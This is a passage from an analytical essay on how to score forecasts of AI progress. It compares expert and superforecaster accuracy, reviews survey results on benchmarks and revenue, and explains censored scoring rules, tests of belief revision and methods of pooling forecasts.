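| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.60 | 1.55 |

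The averages of 9.7% and 24.6% are hard to interpret on their own, because the probability given to "what happened" depends on how broadly the evaluator defines it. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for a benchmark score is normal, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, and the result is 83. The forecaster gave a 9% chance to a score of 80 or more, a 7% chance to a score from 80 to 90, and a 1.6% chance to a score from 82 to 84. Even a much better forecaster, whose distribution had a mean of 83 and a standard deviation of 5, would have given only an 8% chance to a score between 82.5 and 83.5. An average of 9.7% would be excellent for one-point ranges but poor for twenty-point ones. Dates raise the same problem, since "by the end of 2025" gets more probability than "during 2025".

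The ratio between the two groups' probabilities depends much less on the ranges, provided both groups faced the same ones, because narrowing a range lowers both probabilities by a similar factor. Experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to a Bayes factor of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the same improvements in language models drove all four, and if the outcomes are so closely related that they count as a single observation, the factor is under 3 to 1.

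In August 2023, Steinhardt checked the width of the tournament forecasts for 2024 by comparing them with the Metaculus forecast at the time, which had about a year's more information. A calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile should have a 5% chance of being too low. Going by the Metaculus forecast, the superforecasters' 95th percentile had a 25% chance of being too low on MATH and a 50% chance on MMLU, while the experts' had chances of 15% and 30%. The experts did better, even though the gap between their median and 95th percentile was smaller, because their distributions were centred higher.

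A slightly longer tail would have helped the experts too. On MATH, their median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. Steinhardt's median was almost the same, 80.7%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%. That reduced the chance of a result above it from 15% to 7%. He credits practice at calibration.

The superforecasters' early MATH forecasts were far worse. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, and the best score passed that level a year early. Many had not accounted for Minerva, which appeared around the time the first forecasts were due.

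The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but this advantage disappears across all 38 questions. Overall, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better AI scores may reflect general optimism about their own fields as much as special insight.

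Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suit such baselines. A no-change forecast would have done badly on MATH, so the overall result doesn't show that simple baselines beat people on AI.

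Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change baseline, and none that they beat the trend.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The next large exercise covered only the year ahead. The AI Digest, a site that follows AI progress, surveyed 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter. They were unusually confident of rapid progress. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

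Epoch AI compared the survey forecasts with the results. The starting benchmark scores in the table include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024, soon after the survey opened.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
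| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

The median forecaster was close on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, expecting 96% and 94% of the actual rise in score, but expected only 57% of the rise on Cybench. Based on respondents' reasons, Epoch AI suspects that some neglected the existing trend and that others expected companies to avoid publicising a model's hacking ability. On SWE-Bench Verified, the median forecaster expected almost twice the actual rise.

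The FrontierMath median was nearly perfect because errors in opposite directions happened to cancel out. The median of the forecasts made before the o3 announcement was about 30% below the result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. The measurements also changed during the year. The 24% starting score came from OpenAI's own testing, while the final result came from Epoch AI's, which tends to give lower scores. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July. Errors of a few points are therefore weak evidence of how well the respondents understood AI progress.

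The respondents' revenue forecasts were too low by much more than changes in measurement could explain. The survey gave a starting figure from August 2024, and the true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold. Even people who expected dramatic advances in AI didn't expect revenue to grow so quickly.

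Forecasters overestimated how much public concern would grow. The share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem rose by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecaster expected a rise of more than 1.5. A forecast of no change would have had about an eighth of the median forecast's error.

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three levels rose, giving an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% each time would have scored. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question was never resolved.

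Respondents who underestimated the biological and chemical risk often argued that a model was unlikely to help an expert develop a novel threat. That may have been right, but the OpenAI rule used to settle the forecast could also be met by a model that gave meaningful help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met this second condition, so some of the error came from considering only the first.

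Respondents could also add 80% intervals, and about a third to two-fifths of those answering each question did. Across the seven questions, about 702 of 906 intervals (77%) contained the result. These intervals were much better calibrated than those in the experiments described earlier, in which people's 90% intervals contained the truth only about half the time. Coverage was 81% for the benchmarks and 65% for revenue and public concern.

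However, these 906 intervals cover only seven outcomes. If every respondent had given the same interval for a question, coverage on that question would have been 0% or 100%, however well calibrated they were. The people who volunteered intervals may also have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI raised its OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing the analysis, so the coverage figure for that benchmark may be out of date.

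Readers cannot judge sharpness from the published results, because Epoch AI reports how many intervals contained each result but not how wide they were. On SWE-Bench Verified, an interval of 78% to 90% counts the same towards the 87% coverage as one of 40% to 98%, although their interval scores are 12 and 58. The median width for each question would at least show whether respondents achieved good coverage by giving very wide ranges. Average interval scores would show how well they balanced width against misses.

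### Forecasts for 2026

Some forecasters publish the width of their ranges. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, gave 20th and 80th percentiles, which form a 60% interval, for several of her 2026 forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. One forecast was for METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task that the best AI system completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

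| Quantity at the end of 2026 | Starting value | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR 50% time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 15 h | 24 h | About 40 h |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists, in percentage points | +4.4 | −10 | +4 | +8 |

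Cotra had badly underestimated revenue the year before, forecasting $17 billion, and her new range runs from a doubling to a tenfold rise. Her time-horizon range is narrower, with a top 2.7 times the bottom, compared with five times for revenue. The time-horizon forecast was the first to look wrong, and by early March it already seemed clearly too conservative, according to her August review on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

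The top of that range would be hard to score. Cotra's 80th percentile was that the horizon would be too long for METR to measure accurately, and 40 hours was her guess at its actual length. An evaluator could avoid the problem by asking forecasters separately for the probability that METR reports no reliable upper figure, and scoring that as a yes-or-no question.

She also forecast that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would be 169 at the end of December 2026. The top score was 154 when she made the forecast and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her median almost exactly matched the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, November 2026). If the top score had been 169 at the end of December and kept rising at the earlier pace, it would have reached 174 in late April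 2027, so progress was more than five months ahead of Cotra's forecast. She gave no range for the index.

Cotra also listed ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of the five easier ones by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. She reviewed them in mid-August with the help of two AI models. By then, AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks: playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad. It had probably done a third, creating a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, but it seemed on track to make a coherent four-minute video. Of the harder tasks, only writing a publishable mathematics paper seemed close to done. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but people disagreed about whether the systems could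 explain their work well enough to write the papers.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of completed tasks alone doesn't show this. If each task's chance of being completed was steady from mid-January to December, her forecasts implied that about 3.7 of the ten would be done by mid-August. Between two and four were done, depending on how strictly one counts. A final tally in January will be a better test, because before the deadline tasks can be confirmed as done but not as missed.

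Another set of forecasts was overtaken or nearly overtaken even sooner. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP asked its panel how long METR's 80% time horizon, a stricter measure that requires 80% success, would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

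That result was already above the public's median and needed to rise only 10% to reach the experts'. As with LEAP's LiveCodeBench Pro forecast, the medians can't show whether panellists had thought such rapid progress was plausible.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, that year. On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, September 2026). The 5% forecast has a log score of 3.00 and a Brier score of 0.90.

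One such miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Alexander claims more broadly that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year and that methods which work elsewhere fail in this field, though he notes that some experts see no problem. The errors in the contests above were mostly underestimates, as he claims, but correcting every AI forecast upwards would have worsened the 2022 forecast for altered images, the 2025 forecast for SWE-Bench Verified and the forecast of public concern. Cotra's 2025 forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath.

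### A million questions on every subject

Forecasts across all subjects have a much better reputation. A team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University studied about a million settled questions from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, and published the study in the journal PNAS in October 2026. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reports that events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, over horizons from hours to years. The forecasts were well calibrated even early on, when little information was available.

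According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the study found that the platforms' probabilities were too high for events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low for elections. Technology is one of twelve broad fields in the study and includes much more than AI, so the result doesn't show which way the platforms erred on AI questions. It need not contradict the record on AI, where forecasters have mostly expected too little progress.

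The two findings could also both be true of AI. Many technology questions ask whether a company will launch something by a certain date, and launches are often late. Benchmark questions ask how high a score will go. Forecasters could easily be too optimistic about product schedules and too pessimistic about what the products will be able to do. To test this, someone would have to separate the AI questions in the data and sort them by type.

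Good calibration on a million questions also doesn't show how informative the forecasts were. Decker (2026) raised this objection in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* after Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, wrote of the result, "Can't beat that." Decker compared the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts. The markets' scores were consistently better, except against sports-betting odds, so the markets seem to be informative as well as calibrated.

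In the study, forecasts became more accurate as an event approached, mainly because forecasters got better at discrimination. A crowd can therefore be calibrated about a distant event while knowing little about it.

### Whether skill carries over to long-range questions

Ideally, evaluators could use accuracy on short-range questions to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to do this, but the attempt has so far failed. The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

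This result compares participants' short-range accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risks, since nobody yet knows whose long-term forecasts are right. The most accurate short-range forecasters don't share a distinctive view of those risks, so selecting them would not much change the group's answer. The result doesn't show whether they will also be the best long-range forecasters.

A modest correlation could also have gone undetected. With 169 participants, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck accounts for much of anyone's score on 38 questions, which weakens any observed correlation. If half the variation in accuracy scores came from luck, the underlying correlation would have to be about 0.21 to produce an observed one of 0.15.

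The 2025 survey gives a similar result for a different belief. Respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

People can agree about benchmarks and still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that general AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how closely they think benchmark scores track progress towards AI that can do everything. Two such forecasters could make the same FrontierMath forecast and get the same score every year, without anyone learning which of them has the better timeline.

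Skill may not even carry over between short-range questions. The people who forecast benchmark scores well in 2025 were wrong about revenue by a factor of nearly two. AI forecasting systems show a similar weakness. Alexander writes that they now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested the systems available about a year before he wrote, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen *if* something else does. Many important questions about AI risk take this form. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

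More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, and the institute can then compare accuracy over three years with accuracy over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The experts' log score will be better by 2.20 if he has, while the superforecasters' will be better by only 0.08 if he hasn't. The two groups' scores may therefore still be close after eight years.

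## Scoring a forecast of a date that has not arrived

A timeline forecast may stay open for decades, whereas a question with a 2030 deadline will settle in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, points out that nobody can judge forecasters by how accurately they predicted general AI, because it is a one-time event that hasn't happened. The review adds that older predictions about AI don't help much, because most were informal and had vague targets, and nobody tracked them systematically. It cites an analysis of 95 such predictions by Armstrong and Sotala, who found that experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts, and much like earlier predictions that had already failed.

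The objection holds for a forecaster who names only a year, because someone who says "around 2045" has made no claim about 2026. But a probability distribution over dates assigns a probability to every year, including those that have passed. If a forecaster gave a 30% chance that AI would reach some milestone this year and it didn't, that is weak evidence against the forecast, and a scoring rule can measure its strength.

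### What a quiet year is worth

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. They know only that these patients' deaths will come after the trial's last day. Statisticians call such a date *censored*, and they have a version of the log score for it. Let *S*(*t*) be the forecaster's probability that the event comes later than time *t*. The loss is

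- −ln *S*(*t*) if the event has not come by time *t*,
- −ln *f*(*T*) if it came at an earlier date *T*, where *f* is the forecaster's probability density.

An evaluator who works in whole years can replace the density with the probability the forecaster gave to the year in which the event occurred.

Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that this score is proper. It is the ordinary log score applied to what the evaluator can observe, which is the exact date if the event has happened and "later than *t*" if it hasn't.

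Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance that a milestone arrives by the end of the year, and another gives 3%.

| Outcome | Loss for 30% | Loss for 3% | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 0.357 | 0.030 | 1.4 to 1 for the 3% forecaster |
| Event | 1.204 | 3.507 | 10 to 1 for the 30% forecaster |

A year without an arrival favours the forecaster who gave 3%, but only slightly, because both forecasters thought that outcome more likely. If they give the same probabilities every year, about seven such years would provide as much evidence for the 3% forecaster as one arrival would provide for the other.

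The losses add up over the years as long as each year's probability is the chance that the event happens that year *if it has not happened already*. An evaluator can therefore treat a timeline forecast as a series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each year, that stops when the event happens.

Evidence from years without the event builds up even more slowly when the forecast dates are further away. Suppose two forecasters each assume a constant yearly chance of arrival, but one has a median 5 years away and the other 30. Every six years without the event doubles the odds in favour of the later forecast, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 26 years. RAND's objection is therefore right that nobody can yet say with confidence who is good at forecasting general AI, but wrong if it means the forecasts can't be scored at all.

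The score depends on *S*(*t*) only up to today, so two forecasters who agree about that period get the same loss, even if one has a median of 2035 and the other 2200.

Rindt and colleagues' proof assumes that the reason observation stops is unrelated to when the event would have happened. A fixed review date satisfies this assumption. It fails if a benchmark's maintainers retire the benchmark because AI systems have almost solved it. Recording the milestone as "not reached by the time the benchmark closed" would then favour forecasters who expected slow progress, although the milestone was probably only months away.

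### Scoring each year-end

The Brier score works for dates too. At the end of each year, the evaluator checks whether the event has happened and compares the result with *F*, the forecaster's cumulative probability that it would have happened by then. Suppose the two forecasters above keep to 30% and 3% a year, and the event comes in the third year. The 30% forecaster's cumulative probabilities for the three year-ends are 30%, 51% and 66%, and the 3% forecaster's are 3%, 6% and 9%. The table shows their running total scores.

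| End of year | Brier total, 30% a year | Brier total, 3% a year | Log total, 30% a year | Log total, 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no event) | 0.090 | 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 2 (no event) | 0.350 | 0.004 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| 3 (event) | 0.468 | 0.837 | 1.92 | 3.57 |

The log score is final once the event happens, but the Brier total keeps growing because each later year-end is scored too. The later forecaster gave only an 11% chance that the event would happen by the end of year 4, so that year-end adds to their total. If the evaluator kept adding years indefinitely, the totals would reach 0.58 and 14.1, which are the forecasters' CRPS values in years, with year-ends as the thresholds. Like any CRPS, these totals penalize near misses only slightly, such as when a forecaster was confident of December and the milestone comes in January.

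Once the event happens, the answers for all later years are known, and some researchers use a score, the survival-CRPS, that includes them. If the event happens before the review date, the score includes even the years after that date. If it doesn't, the score includes only the years up to the review. Rindt and colleagues show that this makes the score improper. Any doubt that the event will have happened by the years after the review can only worsen a forecaster's score, because those years are included only when it already has. With a fixed review date, the forecaster therefore does best by claiming that the event is certain to happen by that date, whatever they believe. In one of Rindt and colleagues' simulated examples, where a lower loss is better, the survival-CRPS gave a false distribution a loss of 1.65 and the true one 3.88. The censored log score ranked them correctly, with losses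 of 0.63 for the false distribution and 0.51 for the true one.

The evaluator can fix this by adding up scores only to a fixed review date, whether or not the event has happened by then. The evaluator will then know whether the event had happened by each year-end included in the total. Each year-end forecast gets an ordinary Brier score, so the total is a proper score.

Medical researchers often score forecasts of censored dates with a Brier score that gives extra weight to the patients still in a study, to make up for those who dropped out. This score is proper if the weights are right and dropping out is unrelated to the patients' characteristics, but not in general. In another example from Rindt and colleagues, a false distribution scored 0.204 and the true one 0.220, where lower is better. AI forecasts don't need these weights if the evaluator reviews every milestone on the same day.

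*Concordance* measures only how often a model puts two events in the right order. It can be high even when all the dates are badly wrong. A forecaster who correctly expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal before it could run a company would score well on concordance, even if they had put both events in the 2090s.

### Late forecasts lead until the event comes

Even a proper score is misleading before the event happens. Until then, the loss at time *t* is −ln *S*(*t*), which is lowest for the forecaster who gave the event the smallest chance of happening by *t*. A forecaster who says "never" has a loss of zero every year, but if the event happens, the loss becomes infinite.

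Suppose the true chance of the milestone arriving is 15% a year. The 30% forecaster is better, with an expected loss of 0.48 in the first year against 0.55 for the 3% forecaster. But the 3% forecaster has an 85% chance of being ahead after one year, and a 61% chance of still being ahead after three because the milestone has not arrived.

This is consistent with the proof that the score is proper, because the proof concerns the average over all outcomes, including early arrivals. If an evaluator looks only at milestones that are still outstanding, the forecaster who expected the latest dates always gets the best score. Scoring only the benchmarks on which results jumped is the same mistake, but with the opposite bias.

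The evaluator can avoid this problem by setting a list of milestones in advance, including some that are likely to arrive soon, and scoring the whole list at every review. It also helps to publish how far each forecaster's score would fall behind if the event happened. In the example, the 3% forecaster leads by 0.33 after a year without the event but would fall behind by 2.30 if it happened.

An evaluator can also compare a forecaster's loss with the loss the forecast implied. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening in a given year expects an average loss of 0.61 for that year. If the event doesn't happen, their loss is 0.36, which is better than they expected. Years without the event are strong evidence against a forecast only when the forecast put most of its probability on those years. If a forecaster's 95th percentile passes without the event, the date will fall outside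 their 90% interval, and the evaluator can record the miss before the date is known.

### A milestone that came early

The reversal has already happened with one AI milestone. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the LEAP survey asked 277 experts how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median probabilities were 10%, 20% and 60%. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8, 2026, less than a year after the survey closed.

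| Deadline | Median expert | Log loss | Brier score | Forecast from the historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 2.30 | 0.81 | 9% |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 1.61 | 0.64 | 19% |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 46% |

LEAP's summary highlighted the 60% forecast. Scored alone, it has a lower loss than the 0.69 of a 50% forecast. But the event happened 14 years before that deadline, and the 2027 forecast shows how unexpected that was. A forecast for one distant deadline can't distinguish someone who expected the event next year from someone who expected it just before the deadline. The three rows describe a single event, though, so they count as one observation.

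The last column is a simple baseline that continues the past rate of solutions. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prizes were announced, a rate of 4% a year. This baseline almost exactly matches the median expert's figures for 2027 and 2030. AI had solved none of the problems, so the experts were allowing for some progress in AI. But their near-term median was no higher than if they expected AI to solve the problems at the rate humans had.

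If the chance of a solution was constant within each period, the median expert's figures imply a median date in late 2037 and about a 4% chance of a solution by September 8, 2026. A calibrated forecaster would see an outcome that early about once in 23 questions, so this outcome is weak evidence that the experts' distributions were badly wrong.

The result is better evidence about individual experts, because they disagreed so much. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of experts gave a solution by the end of 2027 a probability of 3% or less, while a tenth gave it 44.5% or more. If 2027 had ended without a solution, an expert at 3% would have beaten one at 44.5% by 0.56 in log score. Because a solution has arrived, the expert at 3% is instead behind by 2.70, a Bayes factor of about 15 to 1 in favor of the expert at 44.5%.

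The experts who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Those who gave low ones often argued that such problems needed deep new concepts, which current AI couldn't supply. Some also thought the 2027 and 2030 dates were nearly impossible to meet because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award.

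That last argument was about the award, which LEAP's settlement rule doesn't require. The rule requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prizes, that AI found a solution or that humans found one with substantial AI help. If help is at issue, a panel of five mathematicians decides whether it was substantial. An expert who was forecasting the award instead could have given 1% for 2027 and been right, since the two years won't be up until September 2028. As with the scenario question in LEAP's first survey, a score can't separate poor judgment about AI from a different reading of the question.

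Formal settlement may also lag behind the event. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as apparently settled and the prize process as deliberately unhurried. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of another prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, called the announcement historic but again defended taking time to evaluate proofs. For scoring, the relevant date is when the solution appeared. An evaluator who recorded "no event" until the institute finished its review would leave forecasters who predicted late dates in the lead for months or years longer.

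The wording matters even more for a stricter question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), which asks when an AI "operating independently" will solve one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges collaboration between mathematicians and AI models. Such collaboration easily fits LEAP's wording but may not count as operating independently.

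In June 2026, the 17 forecasters on the Metaculus question together gave a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030, with a median of December 2035. The question puts all dates before 2030 into a single category, so an evaluator can't calculate *S*(*t*) for the end of 2026, 2027 or 2028. If no proof qualifies, the forecast will go untested until 2030. To learn from years in which no proof qualifies, an evaluator would have to ask for separate probabilities for the next few years.

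### Testing revisions without an outcome

Evaluators can also learn from how a forecaster's probabilities change before the outcome is known. A coherent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to give later. If they expect to say 60% next month, they should say 60% now. This limits how much they should expect their probabilities to change.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the idea into a test. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability, and *uncertainty* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting more certain of the answer.

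The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability moves from *p* to *q*, then movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

A coherent forecaster expects *q* to equal *p* on average, so the expected value of the right-hand side is zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

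Now suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2035, cuts it to 20% after a disappointing year, and raises it to 65% after a strong one:

- movement = 0.30² + 0.45² = 0.2925
- reduction in uncertainty = 0.50 × 0.50 − 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.0225

The forecast moved 13 times as much as the forecaster's gain in certainty would justify on average. This looks like overreaction, but one series this short can't establish it. A coherent forecaster at 20% can have up to a 31% chance of later reaching 65%, because 0.31 × 65% is about 20%. The news may really have been bad one year and good the next.

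A single series of forecasts can fail the test only if it swings many times. If the series starts at 50%, its expected movement can't exceed 0.25, so a coherent forecaster has at most a 5% chance of movement above 5. Augenblick and Rabin also bound how much movement can vary, which lowers this cutoff to 2.69. The forecaster in the example would need about a dozen more 45-point swings to reach it.

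A series of forecasts can never fail the test just because it moves very little. Someone who says 50% for ten years may be ignoring the news, or there may have been no news worth reacting to. Passing also doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything, because someone who gives the base rate until the answer is known can be coherent.

The test is more useful when applied to many series together, where the average difference between movement and uncertainty reduction should be close to zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about ten series like the one above, ideally on unrelated questions. The average also depends on how events unfold, so excess movement can come from a poor model of the world as well as from overreaction to news.

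The test found a problem in geopolitical forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. On the betting exchange Betfair, by contrast, price movement roughly matched the fall in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin had removed high-frequency changes that looked like trading noise.

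Later work suggests why forecasters of AI might show the same excess. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found in experiments and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Most monthly AI news is weak evidence about a milestone in the 2030s, so forecasters who update often probably revise too much. But underreacting to a real breakthrough would reduce total movement, and the two errors could cancel out in the average.

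The test requires a series of probabilities for the same event by the same deadline. Probabilities that the event will happen "within ten years" don't qualify, because the deadline moves with every update. A series of expected dates doesn't qualify either. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, however erratic, some coherent forecaster would be likely to produce it.

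Timeline forecasters most often publish and revise medians, which are even harder to interpret because they can move without any change of mind. The forecaster who gives 3% a year always has a median about 23 years away, so after ten years without the event, the median date is ten years later. Probabilities for a fixed deadline also change as years pass without the event. At 30% a year, the chance of the event by a deadline three years away starts at 66%, then falls to 51% after one such year and 30% after two. That decline is coherent because it balances the chance that the event would have happened and raised the probability to 100%.

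## Combining several forecasters' distributions

Most headline forecasts of AI combine answers from dozens or thousands of people, which statisticians call *pooling*. According to *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Robert Clemen's 1989 review found "virtually unanimous" evidence that combining predictions makes them more accurate, and taking medians clearly helped in the 2022 tournament. But the pooling method also affects the width of the result, so two organisers with the same answers can publish intervals that differ in width by a factor of two.

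### Three ways to pool

Suppose two forecasters predict when AI will reach some milestone. Both give a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, but one centres it on 2028 and the other on 2034.

*Averaging probabilities* means averaging, for each date, the two forecasters' probabilities that the milestone will have arrived by then. The combined distribution has humps at 2028 and 2034. Its variance is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their central dates, 1.5² + 3² = 11.25, so its standard deviation is 3.35 years.

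*Averaging quantiles* means averaging the dates that the forecasters give for each probability. The forecasters' 5th percentiles are about 2025.5 and 2031.5, so the pooled 5th percentile is 2028.5. Doing the same for every percentile gives a single normal distribution centred on 2031, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

The *median of medians* uses only the middle of each forecast, so it gives a single year, here 2031, with no width. Many of LEAP's headline figures are medians of medians, such as the forecast that generative AI will assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030.

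| Method | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Chance of arrival within six months of 2031 | Chance of arrival within six months of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 3.35 years | 2026.1 to 2035.9 | 4% | 13% |
| Averaging quantiles | 1.5 years | 2028.5 to 2033.5 | 26% | 4% |

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl et al., 2013) shows that the probability average and the quantile average always have the same mean, and that the quantile average is always sharper. In this example, the quantile average oddly gives a 26% chance to the twelve months around 2031, although each forecaster gave that period only 4%.

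With three or more forecasters, an organiser can also take the median of whole distributions. If a third forecaster has the same spread and a centre of 2030, the median pool is that forecaster's distribution. It would not change if the 2034 forecaster moved their centre to 2060, whereas the quantile average would move almost nine years later. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) compared median pooling with averaged probabilities on six milestones from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Averaging probabilities is the method behind the widely reported 2047 date. The median pool was more concentrated for every milestone, giving lower probabilities of arrival by early dates and higher ones by late dates.

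### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them miscalibrated

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that any weighted average of calibrated probability forecasts that differ from each other is uncalibrated and not sharp enough.

Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident one, because forecasters who differ usually know different things. Suppose an event has a 50% base rate, and two forecasters each have an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each forecasts 80% or 20%, depending on the clue, and is perfectly calibrated. When both forecast 80%, their average is also 80%. But each clue multiplies the odds by four, so together they make the odds 16 to 1, and the event happens 94% of the time. When the forecasters disagree, the average of 50% is correct.

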